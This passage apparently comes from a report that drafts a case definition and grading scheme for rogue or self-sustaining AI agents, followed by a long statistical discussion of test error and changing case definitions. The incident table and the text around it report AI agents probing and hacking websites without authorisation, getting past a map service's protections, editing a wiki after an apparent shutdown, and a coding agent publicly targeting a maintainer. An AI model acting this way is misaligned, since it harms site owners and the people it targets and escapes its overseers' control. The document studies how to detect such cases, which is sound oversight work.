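Further proof that an agent misbehaved cannot show that it supports itself, and the evidence in these cases indicates that these agents did not. The transcripts that establish what Claude did in Anthropic's tests also establish that Anthropic was running it. OpenAI's acknowledgements likewise identify the company as the operator of the agents on DseWiki and in Australia. An agent whose owner supplies the computers fails the self-funding criterion, and none of the reports describes an agent earning money or moving itself to computing power it had taken.

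Persistence is harder to judge for DseWiki. The ZZZ pages preserved the agents' messages, and a later agent that used them would meet only grade 1. The edits of July 1–2 look more serious because they came after an apparent shutdown, and anyone can check them in the wiki's public history. On September 4, when nobody had confirmed who was running the agents, those edits were a sign of persistence as well as good evidence of model choice. Under the draft, the report therefore counted for one day as a suspected case of a self-sustaining rogue agent.

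OpenAI's statement on September 5 removed the reason for suspicion. The agents belonged to OpenAI and ran almost entirely on a cloud service it uses, so they had an owner supplying their computers. The July agents were probably a new batch OpenAI had launched itself. A compiler could discard the report under this definition but confirm it under the other.

### The results and the disputed grades

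| Event | Unauthorised agent activity | Evidence that decided the grade | Self-sustaining rogue agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DseWiki, with FractalWiki | Confirmed | OpenAI's acknowledgement and the public messages | Suspected on September 4, discarded on September 5 |
| Scans of the UN trade site | Probable | The link through FractalWiki | Not a case |
| Small finds with no matching string or address | Open sightings | No known operator and no sign that the posts were out of bounds | Not a case |
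| University of New Mexico library and Data USA | Suspected (two cases) | Attempts to hack that changed as earlier ones failed | Not a case |
| Agents on Tencent's cloud | Suspected | Sensible replies and attempts to get past Amap's protections | Not a case |
| Anthropic's incidents | Probable (four cases) | Anthropic's own transcripts | Not a case |
| Australian government sites, including the Medicare portal | Confirmed | OpenAI's acknowledgement and the scanning records | Not a case |

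Two careful graders could still disagree about several rows. One might keep DseWiki at suspected on September 4, because the draft's five kinds of evidence don't include an operator's reaction to its own agents. The general rule for moderate evidence allows that reaction to count, but a later version should make this explicit. The same grader might wait beyond September 5 to confirm the case, because OpenAI's short acknowledgement doesn't specify what limits the agents had.

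The July edits could be a second case. They concerned a different topic, and if OpenAI stopped the earlier agents in June, the rules require a new entry. The table keeps the July edits in the same entry as the earlier activity because OpenAI has not said that it stopped anything. A grader who discards the self-sustaining case because they think the July agents were new also has good reason to split the entry.

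If OpenAI's records show that the agents in the Australian and DseWiki cases were in contact, the two cases would count as one operation. The total would fall by one, even though the combined entry would include intrusions into government websites. Someone who cares mainly about break-ins would reasonably dislike that result. Another grader might grade the Australian case as probable until the government publishes its logs.

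The table keeps all four Anthropic incidents because the organisations whose systems Claude entered had never given permission. Anthropic had told Claude to attack a target in what both believed was a simulation, so a grader could argue that the instructions called for the hacking and that the cases should be discarded.

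## Measuring how often a definition is wrong

The incidents of 2026 were few and well documented, so graders could argue over each one. Compilers who used the draft routinely would face many more reports, most of them false alarms, and would need to know how many of the cases they counted were real.

### Why rare cases defeat a good test

In a hypothetical example, hosting firms scan 100,000 accounts for self-sustaining rogue agents, and 50 of the accounts belong to such agents. The scan has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, so it flags 45 of those 50 accounts. It also flags 1% of the 99,950 ordinary accounts, which is about 1,000 false positives. Only 45 of the roughly 1,045 flagged accounts are true cases, a positive predictive value of about 4%.

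The firms then check the payment records of every flagged account. This second test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, and its errors are independent of the first test's. It leaves 36 true cases and about 10 false positives, which raises the predictive value to about 78%. If the scan decides which accounts are suspected and the records decide which are probable, readers get a broad list of suspected cases and a shorter list of probable cases that is mostly correct.

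The scan alone missed five agents, but requiring both tests raises that to 14. In a tiered system, the nine that fail only the second test can stay in the suspected tier, but anyone who reads only the probable count will overlook them. Even if none of the 100,000 accounts belonged to a rogue agent, the same procedure would produce about 1,000 suspected cases and 10 probable ones, so finding 10 probable cases would be no evidence that such agents exist.

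*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) simulated COVID-19 screening with the same proportion of infected people, 50 in 100,000. A rapid test alone found 35 of them and produced 2,999 false positives. Following each positive result with a laboratory test left 32 true cases and 60 false positives, and required 3,034 laboratory tests rather than the 100,000 needed to test everyone. When one person in five was infected, about 85% of the rapid test's positive results were correct, and the second test missed another 1,400 infected people. A strict second test is therefore more useful for self-sustaining agents, which are rare or nonexistent, than for unauthorised activity, which is more common.

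A UK legal case involved the same problem in cattle. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) describes a farm where one of 118 animals tested positive for tuberculosis, in a district where the disease is rare. Government policy then required a blood test for the rest of the herd. That test has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 96.5%, yet Lewis and Torgerson calculate that an animal testing positive would have only a 20% chance of being infected.

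### When two tests share a flaw

The rise from 4% to 78% depends on the two tests' errors being independent. If an owner secretly pays an agent's bills through a second wallet, both the public ledger and the hosting firm's invoices will wrongly suggest that the owner isn't paying, and an investigator who treated them as independent tests would be too confident in the result.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two AI models accept the same false claim. It works for any two yes-or-no tests:

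share of non-cases that both tests flag = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two false-positive rates, and r is the correlation between the false positives. In the scan, both rates are 1%. Keeping the number of true cases at 36, the formula gives:

| Correlation (r) | False positives left after both tests | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 78% |
| 0.10 | 109 | 25% |
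| 0.25 | 257 | 12% |
| 0.48 | 485 | 7% |

Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between the written answers of pairs of language models. The correlation of 0.48 between false positives on repeated tests comes from *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024), which includes data on patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Among the 1,299 without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the errors had been unrelated, about 11 people would have had two false positives, but 63 did. Because errors can repeat in this way, *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* recommends following a positive result with a different kind of test.

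Using a second AI model to check the first provides less protection than it seems to. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both missed a multiple-choice question with three wrong answers, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors. Choosing models from different families helps only slightly. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and the share of cases in which both models accepted the same false claim from 9.8% to 8.9%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. A compiler would do better to get a new record, such as the identity of the customers who paid the agent, than to have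 a second model read the same file.

### Correcting an observed proportion

A compiler who knows a test's error rates can estimate how many cases there are without knowing which results are wrong. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard formula in 1978:

true proportion = (observed proportion + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The scan flagged 1.0445% of accounts. The corrected proportion is (0.010445 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0005, or 50 accounts in 100,000, which matches the true proportion.

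The estimate is right only because the example supplies the exact error rates. If the firms believed the scan's specificity was 99.1%, the formula would give 162 agents, and at 98.9% it would give minus 62. For a condition this rare, an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the specificity can make the estimate useless.

Real error rates are never known that precisely. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Another study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. The corrected figure is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. Most of that uncertainty arises because the other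 study estimated specificity from only 32 uninfected people.

The correction can't be computed if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the test then flags cases and non-cases at the same rate and the formula divides by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that estimates also become unstable when the sum is close to 1.

An estimate below zero or above 100% means that the assumed error rates don't fit the observed data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether items in different reviews were similar, set negative estimates to zero. This avoids publishing an impossible number, but researchers should still tell readers when they do it, because the error rates may be wrong for the population being studied.

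The formula cannot recover missed cases when a test flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that took orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Their company's automated quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but a human reviewer found 23 defects in them. In a later set of conversations, the AI judge often described such problems in its notes, but its scoring form had no suitable category for them. The judge filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice", and the final check ignored the scores anyway. A case report form for rogue agents could lose evidence in the same way if it had no field for, say, a copy of the agent running on someone else's server.

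Compilers should also avoid correcting evidence that needs no correction. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of a task, first counts the violations that software can verify mechanically. It applies the Rogan-Gladen formula only to the remaining runs, where an AI judge flags violations too often. Compilers could similarly count cases with decisive records as they stand and correct only the uncertain ones. They would still need to know how many reports someone had examined, because the formula requires a proportion, and a list of websites that volunteers happened to find doesn't provide one.

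### Estimating errors without a reference test

Researchers can estimate the draft definition's error rates by planting staged cases, along with harmless agents, among the reports that graders receive, without telling the graders which are which. If the graders count 32 of 40 staged rogue agents as cases, the estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65–90%.

Specificity needs a much larger sample. By a statistical rule of thumb, a test that makes no mistakes on n non-cases could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 3 ÷ n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless agents with no errors. Even then, the result might not apply to real agents. Lewis and Torgerson distinguish a test's accuracy on laboratory samples from its accuracy on subjects from the population of interest, and good laboratory results don't guarantee good results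 in that population. A rogue agent staged for a study might be much easier to recognise than one trying to hide.

Compilers can detect some errors without knowing any right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "x is greater than y" and "x is less than y". A model that accepts both must be wrong about at least one. A compiler could similarly ask a grader whether a report shows that a person directed the agent, then ask in a separate session whether it shows that nobody did. If the grader says yes both times, at least one answer is wrong. This check finds only contradictions, so a grader who consistently gives the wrong answer will pass. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of written answers, it revealed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted.

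For an expert panel, the usual measure of how far the members agreed before their discussion is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two graders each find two cases among 100 reports, with no overlap. Their 96% agreement looks high, but they agree only on non-cases. Chance alone would produce 96.08% agreement, so kappa is about −0.02.

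Zhang and colleagues had two people label 80 conversations for defects. One flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged nine, with eight in common. They agreed on 90% of the conversations but would have agreed on 74% by chance, so kappa was 0.61. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a defect. Even careful human graders can miss cases, so the list they agree on may be incomplete.

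Kappa can also compare two sources of data. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same rules to classify each month's risk from self-driving cars, first from media reports in the AI Incident Database and then from the collision reports that California requires. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, so kappa was only 0.062. Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should interpret the data. But their evidence is their own reading of the incidents, and they also analysed the collision reports, so it was not a blind test of a panel.

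MIT's reviewers agreed more about the ten incidents' risk level under the EU's AI Act than about their severity. Their agreement on risk level was 0.56, measured with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. At first, four of the eight AI models MIT tested agreed with the reviewers' consensus on risk level less often than chance would predict. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human agreement on all five classifications. But they had tuned the instructions on the same ten incidents, so the model might do worse on new ones. High agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, because graders who misunderstand a rule in the same way will agree.

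A latent class model is a statistical method that treats the true status of each report as hidden. It estimates the proportion of true cases and the error rates by finding the values that best explain the pattern of test results. Three yes-or-no tests have eight possible patterns, such as yes-yes-no. Since the total number of reports is fixed, only seven of the counts of reports with each pattern are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the proportion of true cases, and a sensitivity and a specificity for each test. An analyst can therefore estimate all seven without learning which reports were true cases.

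This works only if the tests' errors are unrelated. If two tests share a flaw, the model may overestimate their accuracy because they agree. Analysts can add terms for shared errors, but each term is another unknown that requires more data or assumptions. Fanshawe and colleagues' stool-test data included only ten patients with a cancer diagnosis, and when they used a latent class model to allow for missed diagnoses, the estimated sensitivity could have been anywhere from 57% to 96%. Compilers would have even less data on self-sustaining agents, because a method like this cannot estimate how often a definition misses cases if the data contain no cases.

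### The stress test by Gomez and colleagues

A definition can also fail because its rules exclude a type of event that it ought to catch. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, looked for such failures by applying a set of rules to ten incidents. The rules were meant to identify incidents that need an international response, and had eight criteria:

1. AI helped to cause the incident.
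2. No exclusion applies, such as one for military uses.
3. The incident requires immediate escalation: help with weapons of mass destruction, the removal of a model's weights, or loss of developer control.
4. It shares a cause with earlier incidents, in which case they are assessed together.
5. It caused a recognised type of harm, and the harm was severe.
6. Containing it requires international coordination.
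7. Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. It was a near miss that revealed a wider weakness.

An incident doesn't have to meet all eight. For example, meeting the third is enough for escalation, while a near miss leads to an alert.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | The GTG-1002 hacking campaign; mass production of sexual deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; the seeding of AI training data with Russian propaganda |
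| Alert (2) | Moltbook's exposed database; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed role for AI; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The coding agent is the closest of these to a rogue agent because nobody had identified its operator or model, but it received only an alert.

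Gomez and colleagues report that the rules worked reliably for sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a role. But they wrote the rules, chose the incidents and judged the results themselves, with no independent answers to check against, so the exercise can reveal weaknesses in the rules but can't measure their sensitivity. The paper is also unclear about two of the five escalations, the deepfakes and the psychological harm. The rules require harm of at least Level 4, and by the paper's account neither case reached that level in any single category. Gomez and colleagues say that grouping related incidents raised the severity, but also that the design has no way to add up harm across categories.

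The exercise is more useful for the four design patterns Gomez and colleagues found in existing laws. Some laws assess incidents one at a time, so they miss harm that builds up from many small events. Some set thresholds that are too vague to test or so high that serious incidents fall below them. Others are designed for events with a clear beginning and end, such as a break-in, and don't suit an agent that pays for its own server for a year without being noticed.

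The most important pattern for rogue agents is waiting for confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues read California's SB 53 as covering the removal of a model's weights only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and the EU's AI Act as requiring harm for nearly all of its "serious incidents". But a developer may see the weights leave its servers and never learn what happened to them. WHO's rules, by contrast, require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues recommend acting before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. A self-sustaining agent could meet all three conditions, partly because it could copy itself long before an independent examiner confirmed the case.

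### What to do about a suspected case

Rejecting confirmed harm as a requirement does not mean treating every suspicion as an emergency. In the scan, there were about 23 flagged accounts for each real agent. A response at that stage is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 23 times as much loss in a real case as it costs per account. After both tests, the ratio falls to about 1.3. The draft therefore starts cheap, reversible actions early and postpones costly ones:

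| Action | When to start |
|---|---|
| Preserve logs, invoices and a sealed copy of the server's disk | Suspected |
| Ask the account holder to show who is in charge of the agent | Suspected |
| Ask the developer to search its records | Suspected |
| Suspend the account | Probable, or suspected if nobody credible answers within three days |
| Give the account's details to other hosting firms | Probable |
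| Name the operator publicly or impose penalties | Confirmed |

The exception for suspending accounts is needed because a case often can't become probable until someone has tried to stop the agent. The three days are a convention. Asking who is in charge is also a test, since the owner of a supervised agent can usually answer, though a rogue agent might invent an owner. None of these delays applies to an attack in progress.

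There are good reasons not to act even this early. About 1,000 of the 1,045 account holders in the example have done nothing wrong, and some would have their private data copied or lose their servers because they missed the message. False positives in COVID-19 screening can similarly lead to needless isolation and distress (Pokharel et al.). A business could maliciously report a rival's account. Companies might share fewer sightings if each one created work for them, and staff who had investigated hundreds of false alarms might dismiss the real one. Writing to an account could also warn a rogue agent and give it time to copy itself elsewhere.

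Policy on this is unsettled. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists whether incident management should be precautionary or purely reactive as a contested question, and RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The objections are strong enough to rule out naming or penalising anyone on suspicion alone. They are weaker against preserving records, because this does little damage if the copy stays sealed and the firm deletes it when the case closes. The hosting firm should copy the disk before it contacts the account holder, to reduce the risk of warning a rogue agent, and watch for large outgoing transfers while it waits for an answer.

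## How a changed definition alters counts and trends

Error rates apply to only one version of a definition, and version 0.1 of the draft won't be the last. Grading the incidents of 2026 showed that its rule on links is probably too strict and that another rule needs to be stated more explicitly. Each revision will change the case count even if AI agents behave as before. Nobody has measured this effect for agents, but epidemiologists have measured it for several diseases.

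### China's seven definitions

China recorded 2,015 new cases of COVID-19 on February 11, 2020, and 15,152 the next day. The National Health Commission's *Feb 13* (2020) briefing explains that Hubei, the province at the centre of the outbreak, had started to include suspected patients whose chest images showed pneumonia, even without a positive test. These "clinical cases" made up 13,332 of the day's total. Without them, the daily count would have fallen slightly, to 1,820. The commission said the change would let doctors start standard treatment sooner.

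The rule came from the fifth of seven definitions that China issued in seven weeks. Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, set out how they differed:

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 15 | Required a link to Wuhan or its wet markets, four clinical signs of viral pneumonia, and a genetic sequence closely matching the virus |
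| 2 | January 18 | Accepted a PCR test instead of sequencing, and no longer required that antibiotics had failed |
| 3 | January 22 | Changed only the grading of severe illness |
| 4 | January 27 | Accepted links to other areas with reported cases, and asked for two types of clinical evidence instead of three |
| 5 | February 4 | Added clinically diagnosed cases, in Hubei only |
| 6 | February 18 | Removed clinically diagnosed cases |
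| 7 | March 3 | Accepted antibody tests |

WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for February 13 continued to count only laboratory-confirmed cases, "for consistency". WHO also asked China when the clinically diagnosed cases had occurred and whether they had previously been suspected cases. A day later it listed the two kinds in separate columns. On February 17 it combined them and warned readers that this explained the "apparent large increase". Its total for China had risen from 46,550 to 70,635 in four days. Most of the difference was clinically diagnosed patients, of whom Hubei already had 15,384 by February 14.

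The surge in China's own figures was brief. The National Health Commission reported 5,090 new cases for February 13, and its count was back down to 2,009 for February 15. A second break followed when Hubei dropped the clinical category, and the commission's count fell from 1,749 new cases on February 18 to 394 on February 19. The commission explained that part of that fall came from ten places in Hubei subtracting 279 clinical cases whose tests had come back negative. Hubei had found 13 new cases outside Wuhan that day, so its net count there was minus 266.

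### What determines a count

A simple formula shows what can change a count:

expected count = ascertainment × (true cases × sensitivity + non-cases × (1 − specificity))

The expression in brackets adds the true cases that meet the definition to the non-cases that also meet it. The formula assumes that people notice and report the same share of both, which is rarely exactly true.

Suppose 1,000 people have a disease, 10,000 have something similar, and half of each group comes to a clinic. An old definition with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 99% gives a count of 0.5 × (400 + 100) = 250. A broader definition, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, gives 0.5 × (800 + 500) = 650. The count is 2.6 times as large, although the number of sick people hasn't changed. The broader definition includes twice as many true cases and five times as many false ones.

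A reported count is the product of several factors, including the share of cases that are detected, so readers can't tell from the count alone which factor has changed. A count could double because there is twice as much disease, twice as much testing or a looser definition. Health departments often change their testing and their definition in the same month.

### A step when the definition changes

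If only the definition changes, the count moves to a new level and stays there. The 2022 revision of the Lyme disease case definition is a fairly close example.

US health departments used to need clinical information, such as whether the patient had the typical spreading rash, to classify a case of Lyme disease. In states with many cases this became too much work, and several, including New York and Massachusetts, adopted their own shortcuts. From January 1, 2022, a new national definition let high-incidence states count cases on laboratory evidence alone. Kugeler, Earley and colleagues, in *Surveillance for Lyme Disease After Implementation of a Revised Case Definition*, compared the 2022 figures with the average for 2017–2019, leaving out 2020 and 2021 because the pandemic had disrupted reporting.

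| Area | Average, 2017–2019 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 144 | 5,052 | 35 times as many |
| New York | 4,345 | 16,798 | +287% |
| Pennsylvania | 10,369 | 8,413 | −19% |
| All high-incidence states | 34,557 | 59,734 | +73% |
| All low-incidence states | 2,561 | 2,817 | +10% |
| United States | 37,118 | 62,551 | +69% |

Kugeler and colleagues at CDC wrote that the increase probably came from the new methods and that the risk of disease had probably not changed. They added that the revision rules out detailed comparison with earlier years. The state figures support their explanation. New York and Massachusetts account for 68% of the national increase, and a real surge in tick-borne disease would probably have affected Pennsylvania too.

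The same revision tightened the rules in low-incidence states, where a probable case now required objective signs of infection. The median rate among those states fell by 24%, but their combined total still rose, largely because of Michigan and Ohio. Describing the new definition only as "broader" would therefore have misled readers about much of the country.

The revision also changed the apparent age pattern and seasonal timing of Lyme disease. Rates rose by 12% among children aged 5–9 but more than doubled among people aged 75–79. Older people may be tested more often. They are also more likely to have had Lyme disease before, and antibodies can stay in the blood for years, so some may have been counted for an old infection. Scientific American's *Spike in Lyme Disease Cases Reflects More Accurate Surveillance* reports CDC's view that such cases are probably a small fraction of the total.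 Health departments knew when the illness began for 68% of the earlier cases but only 5% of those in 2022, so they had to rely on laboratory and reporting dates instead, which peaked two weeks later in the summer.

Even here, the 69% increase isn't due only to the new definition. More sensitive blood tests had come into use since 2019, but some health departments had trouble receiving the results because the tests had no standard codes. The new definition also leaves out many people, including patients who see a doctor before they have produced antibodies. CDC's *Lyme Disease Surveillance and Data* puts the number of people treated for Lyme disease at about 476,000 a year and the number of cases now reported at more than 80,000. The new definition can't directly explain the further rise from 62,551 reported cases unless some health departments took more than a year to adopt it.

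A step like this is most misleading when it matches what readers already expect. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses Lyme disease as an indicator of climate change, because warming should make the disease more common in some parts of the country. EPA's *Technical Documentation* (2024) records that the agency revised all its figures to fit the 2022 definition and the changes in surveillance. Without that revision, readers could have mistaken the effect of these changes for the predicted effect of a warmer climate.

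### False growth

When a definition broadens in stages, the rising counts can look like an accelerating epidemic. Suppose 100 people catch a disease every week, and the definition covers 20% of them in the first week, 40% in the second and 80% in the third. The weekly counts are 20, 40 and 80, so cases appear to be doubling every week.

If the disease really is growing, the two effects add together:

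apparent daily growth rate = true daily growth rate + ln(increase in the share counted) ÷ number of days

Tsang and colleagues tried to separate these two effects for China. They used daily counts of laboratory-confirmed cases, by the date symptoms began, from December 2, 2019 to February 20, 2020. They assumed that infections grew exponentially until the lockdowns of January 23 and then at a different rate, after a delay for incubation, and that each new definition multiplied the share of infections that doctors detected. Because people who are already ill can meet a new definition, they let each new definition affect patients whose symptoms had begun up to ten days earlier. They fitted the model separately to Wuhan, the rest of Hubei and the rest of China, with the same multipliers for all three.

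| Change of definition | Increase in the share of infections counted | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 to 2 | 7.1 times | 4.8–10.9 |
| Version 2 to 4 | 2.8 times | 1.9–4.2 |
| Version 4 to 5 | 4.2 times | 2.6–7.3 |

Multiplied together, these increases mean that version 5 counted about 83 times as large a share of infections as version 1. Tsang and colleagues estimate that if China had used version 5 from the beginning and had enough tests, it would have confirmed 232,000 cases by February 20 (credible interval 161,000 to 359,000), compared with the 55,508 in their data. When they let each definition reach back 15 days instead of ten, the estimate rose to 253,000.

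The effect on the growth rate before January 23 was also large:

| Area | Daily growth, adjusted for definitions | Daily growth, unadjusted | Doubling time, adjusted | Doubling time, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 0.08 | 0.15 | 8.7 days | 4.5 days |
| Rest of Hubei | 0.10 | 0.18 | 7.0 days | 3.9 days |
| Rest of China | 0.10 | 0.19 | 7.0 days | 3.6 days |

A gap of this size is plausible under the formula, since a sevenfold increase in the share of cases counted, spread over four weeks, adds 0.07 to the daily growth rate, which is the difference in Wuhan. The error would have mattered to planners because, over four weeks, cases that double every 4.5 days increase about 75-fold, while those that double every 8.7 days increase about ninefold. The adjustment also lowered the estimated number of people each early patient infected from 2.8–3.5 to 1.8–2.0.

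The individual multipliers are less certain than the general finding. Tsang and colleagues counted only laboratory-confirmed cases, and their total was 55,508 when China's official total had already passed 74,000. The factor of 4.2 therefore doesn't measure the jump on February 12, which came from patients counted without a positive test. They also applied the same multipliers everywhere, although version 5 added its new category only in Hubei.

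A harder problem is that any other improvement in detection in the same weeks would look like an effect of the definitions. Lin and Peng (2021), in *Control strategies against COVID-19 in China*, estimated that the share of infections detected in Wuhan rose from less than 1% before January 23 to more than 70% in early March. That increase of at least seventyfold is close to the 83-fold increase that Tsang and colleagues found, but Lin and Peng attribute it to better testing. The periods differ somewhat, so the match may be partly luck. To reproduce the sudden rise in Hubei, Lin and Peng assumed that its cities detected every infection on February 13. Neither study can show how much of the increase came from testing and how much from definitions, because the two effects multiply each other in the count.

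Researchers disagree about the documents too. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media to Predict COVID-19*, compared the seven editions and judged all the changes "relatively minor" apart from the one that Hubei put into effect on February 12. They saw no abrupt changes in the count when the other editions came out, and treated the February surge as a one-day pulse. But an increase spread over ten days of a steeply rising curve wouldn't look abrupt, so their observation doesn't rule out the multipliers, and looking at a graph is a poor way to check for the effect of a new definition. The conclusion that growth looked faster than it was seems sound, since testing and definitions were both increasing the count.

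### A spike from old cases

A new definition also applies to people who fell ill before it existed, so in the first weeks or months the "true cases" in the formula include a backlog from earlier periods. The count falls once reporters have worked through the backlog.

On January 1, 1993, CDC expanded its definition of AIDS to include adults and adolescents with HIV who had fewer than 200 CD4 cells (a type of immune cell) per microlitre of blood, or whose CD4 cells made up less than 14% of their lymphocytes. It also added three illnesses: tuberculosis of the lungs, recurrent pneumonia and invasive cervical cancer. According to CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition*, reported cases rose 111%, from 49,016 in 1992 to 103,500 in 1993. Of the 1993 cases, 55,432 qualified through the new criteria. The other 48,068 met the old criteria, 2% fewer than in 1992.

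Most of the surge came early in 1993. CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition on AIDS Case Reporting* gives 35,779 cases for the first quarter, against 11,770 a year earlier. Half of the people who qualified only under the new criteria had been diagnosed at least nine months before they were reported, because nobody could report them as AIDS cases until January. By the last quarter, the number of reported cases had fallen to about 19,000.

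CDC warned readers in spring 1993 that the increase was "not expected to be sustained", and wrote a year later that it was probably a "one-time effect". *Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)*, a note on the statistics, calls it "a temporary distortion". CDC had also projected a 75% increase, well below the actual 111%. It attributed the difference to how quickly state and local health departments had adopted the new criteria.

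The warnings only partly worked. The Los Angeles Times' *1993 AIDS Cases Rose 111%, With Wider Definition* (1994) mentioned the definition in its headline, but its first sentence also attributed the rise to a sharp increase in infections among heterosexuals. Reports of people infected through heterosexual contact had risen by 130%. CDC's *Trends in AIDS Diagnosis and Reporting Under the Expanded Surveillance Definition* later estimated the trend without the new definition. For people counted only because of a low CD4 count, it estimated when they would develop an illness that met the earlier criteria, typically 19 months later, and counted them then. With this adjustment, the increase was 23% among people infected through heterosexual contact and 3% among all adults and adolescents (from about 60,000 to about 62,000).

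CDC cautioned against relying only on the 48,068 cases that met the old criteria, because the new definition had changed what doctors reported. Once a low CD4 count was enough, a doctor had less reason to report a later illness that would have qualified a patient under the old rules. But health departments that followed up the new cases sometimes found such illnesses. Cases meeting the old criteria were up 21% on a year earlier in the first quarter of 1993, but down 2% for the whole year.

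The end of a backlog creates a false decline. CDC's *Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome* reports 106,618 cases across all ages in 1993 and 80,691 in 1994, a fall of 24%. CDC expected AIDS-related illnesses, measured consistently, to rise by about 3% that year. A reader who had sensibly dismissed the 1993 increase could still have mistaken the fall for evidence that prevention was working.

China's figures for February 12, 2020 were probably also a backlog, so WHO wanted to know when the clinical cases had occurred. Hubei added 13,332 clinical cases that day and 3,095 the next. A graph by date of report shows a one-day spike, whereas a graph by date of symptoms would spread the same patients over the preceding weeks.

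### Falling fatality and severity

People who die of a disease have usually been ill enough to meet even a narrow definition. A broader definition adds mostly milder cases, and some non-cases, so the case count grows while the number of deaths barely changes. The proportion of cases that end in death therefore falls, and the disease appears less deadly.

By the end of February 11, 2020, mainland China had recorded 1,113 deaths and about 44,650 cases, a ratio of 2.5%. A day later it had recorded 1,367 deaths and 59,804 cases, or 2.3%. The ratio fell even though officials reported 254 deaths that day, up from 97 the day before. The commission had said that its efforts to improve treatment would reduce the fatality rate, but this drop came from the new definition, too soon for any treatment to have worked. WHO's report for February 13 had almost the same number of deaths, 1,368, but counted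 only laboratory-confirmed cases, which gives a ratio of 2.9%.

None of these ratios is a good estimate of how deadly COVID-19 was, since many of the patients were still ill. By February 19, as more of them died, the official ratio had climbed back to 2.8%, with 2,118 deaths. Those deaths would be only 0.9% of the 232,000 cases that Tsang and colleagues estimate for the following day, so the choice of definition could change the apparent fatality rate by a factor of three. McArthur and colleagues suggest that differing definitions may also help explain why some countries reported higher fatality rates than others.

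The AIDS figures show the same thing more simply. Of the people reported in 1993 who met the old criteria, 34% had died by the time of the report, compared with 12% of those who qualified through the new criteria. Including the second group lowered the overall figure to 22%. The median CD4 count was 44 in the first group and 121 in the second, so people who qualified through the new criteria were at an earlier stage of the disease. CDC wanted to count people earlier because this gives earlier notice of changes in transmission. But anyone who compared the 22% with a figure from before 1993 would have overestimated medical progress.

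Counts of AI agents can be misread in the same way. If a later version of the draft included more trivial activity, such as a single stray post, the average harm per case would fall. A developer could then cite the lower average as evidence that its agents had become safer.

### How a narrow definition hides an epidemic

If a definition's sensitivity is close to zero, the count stays close to zero however many true cases there are. China's first published definition of COVID-19 came close to this. It required a link to Wuhan, so it would have hidden any local spread elsewhere, as the exposure requirement later did in Nottingham. The absence of recorded cases would then have seemed to justify the requirement.

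Tsang and colleagues estimate that about 11,000 people in Wuhan who would have met version 5 had fallen ill by January 1, 2020, with an interval of 7,000 to 21,000. The records contain only 114 confirmed cases from that period. Across China, they estimate that 92% of the cases before January 23 went undetected. These figures depend on the same uncertain multipliers as the total of 232,000, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap in Wuhan is about a hundredfold and would still be large even if the estimates were quite far off.

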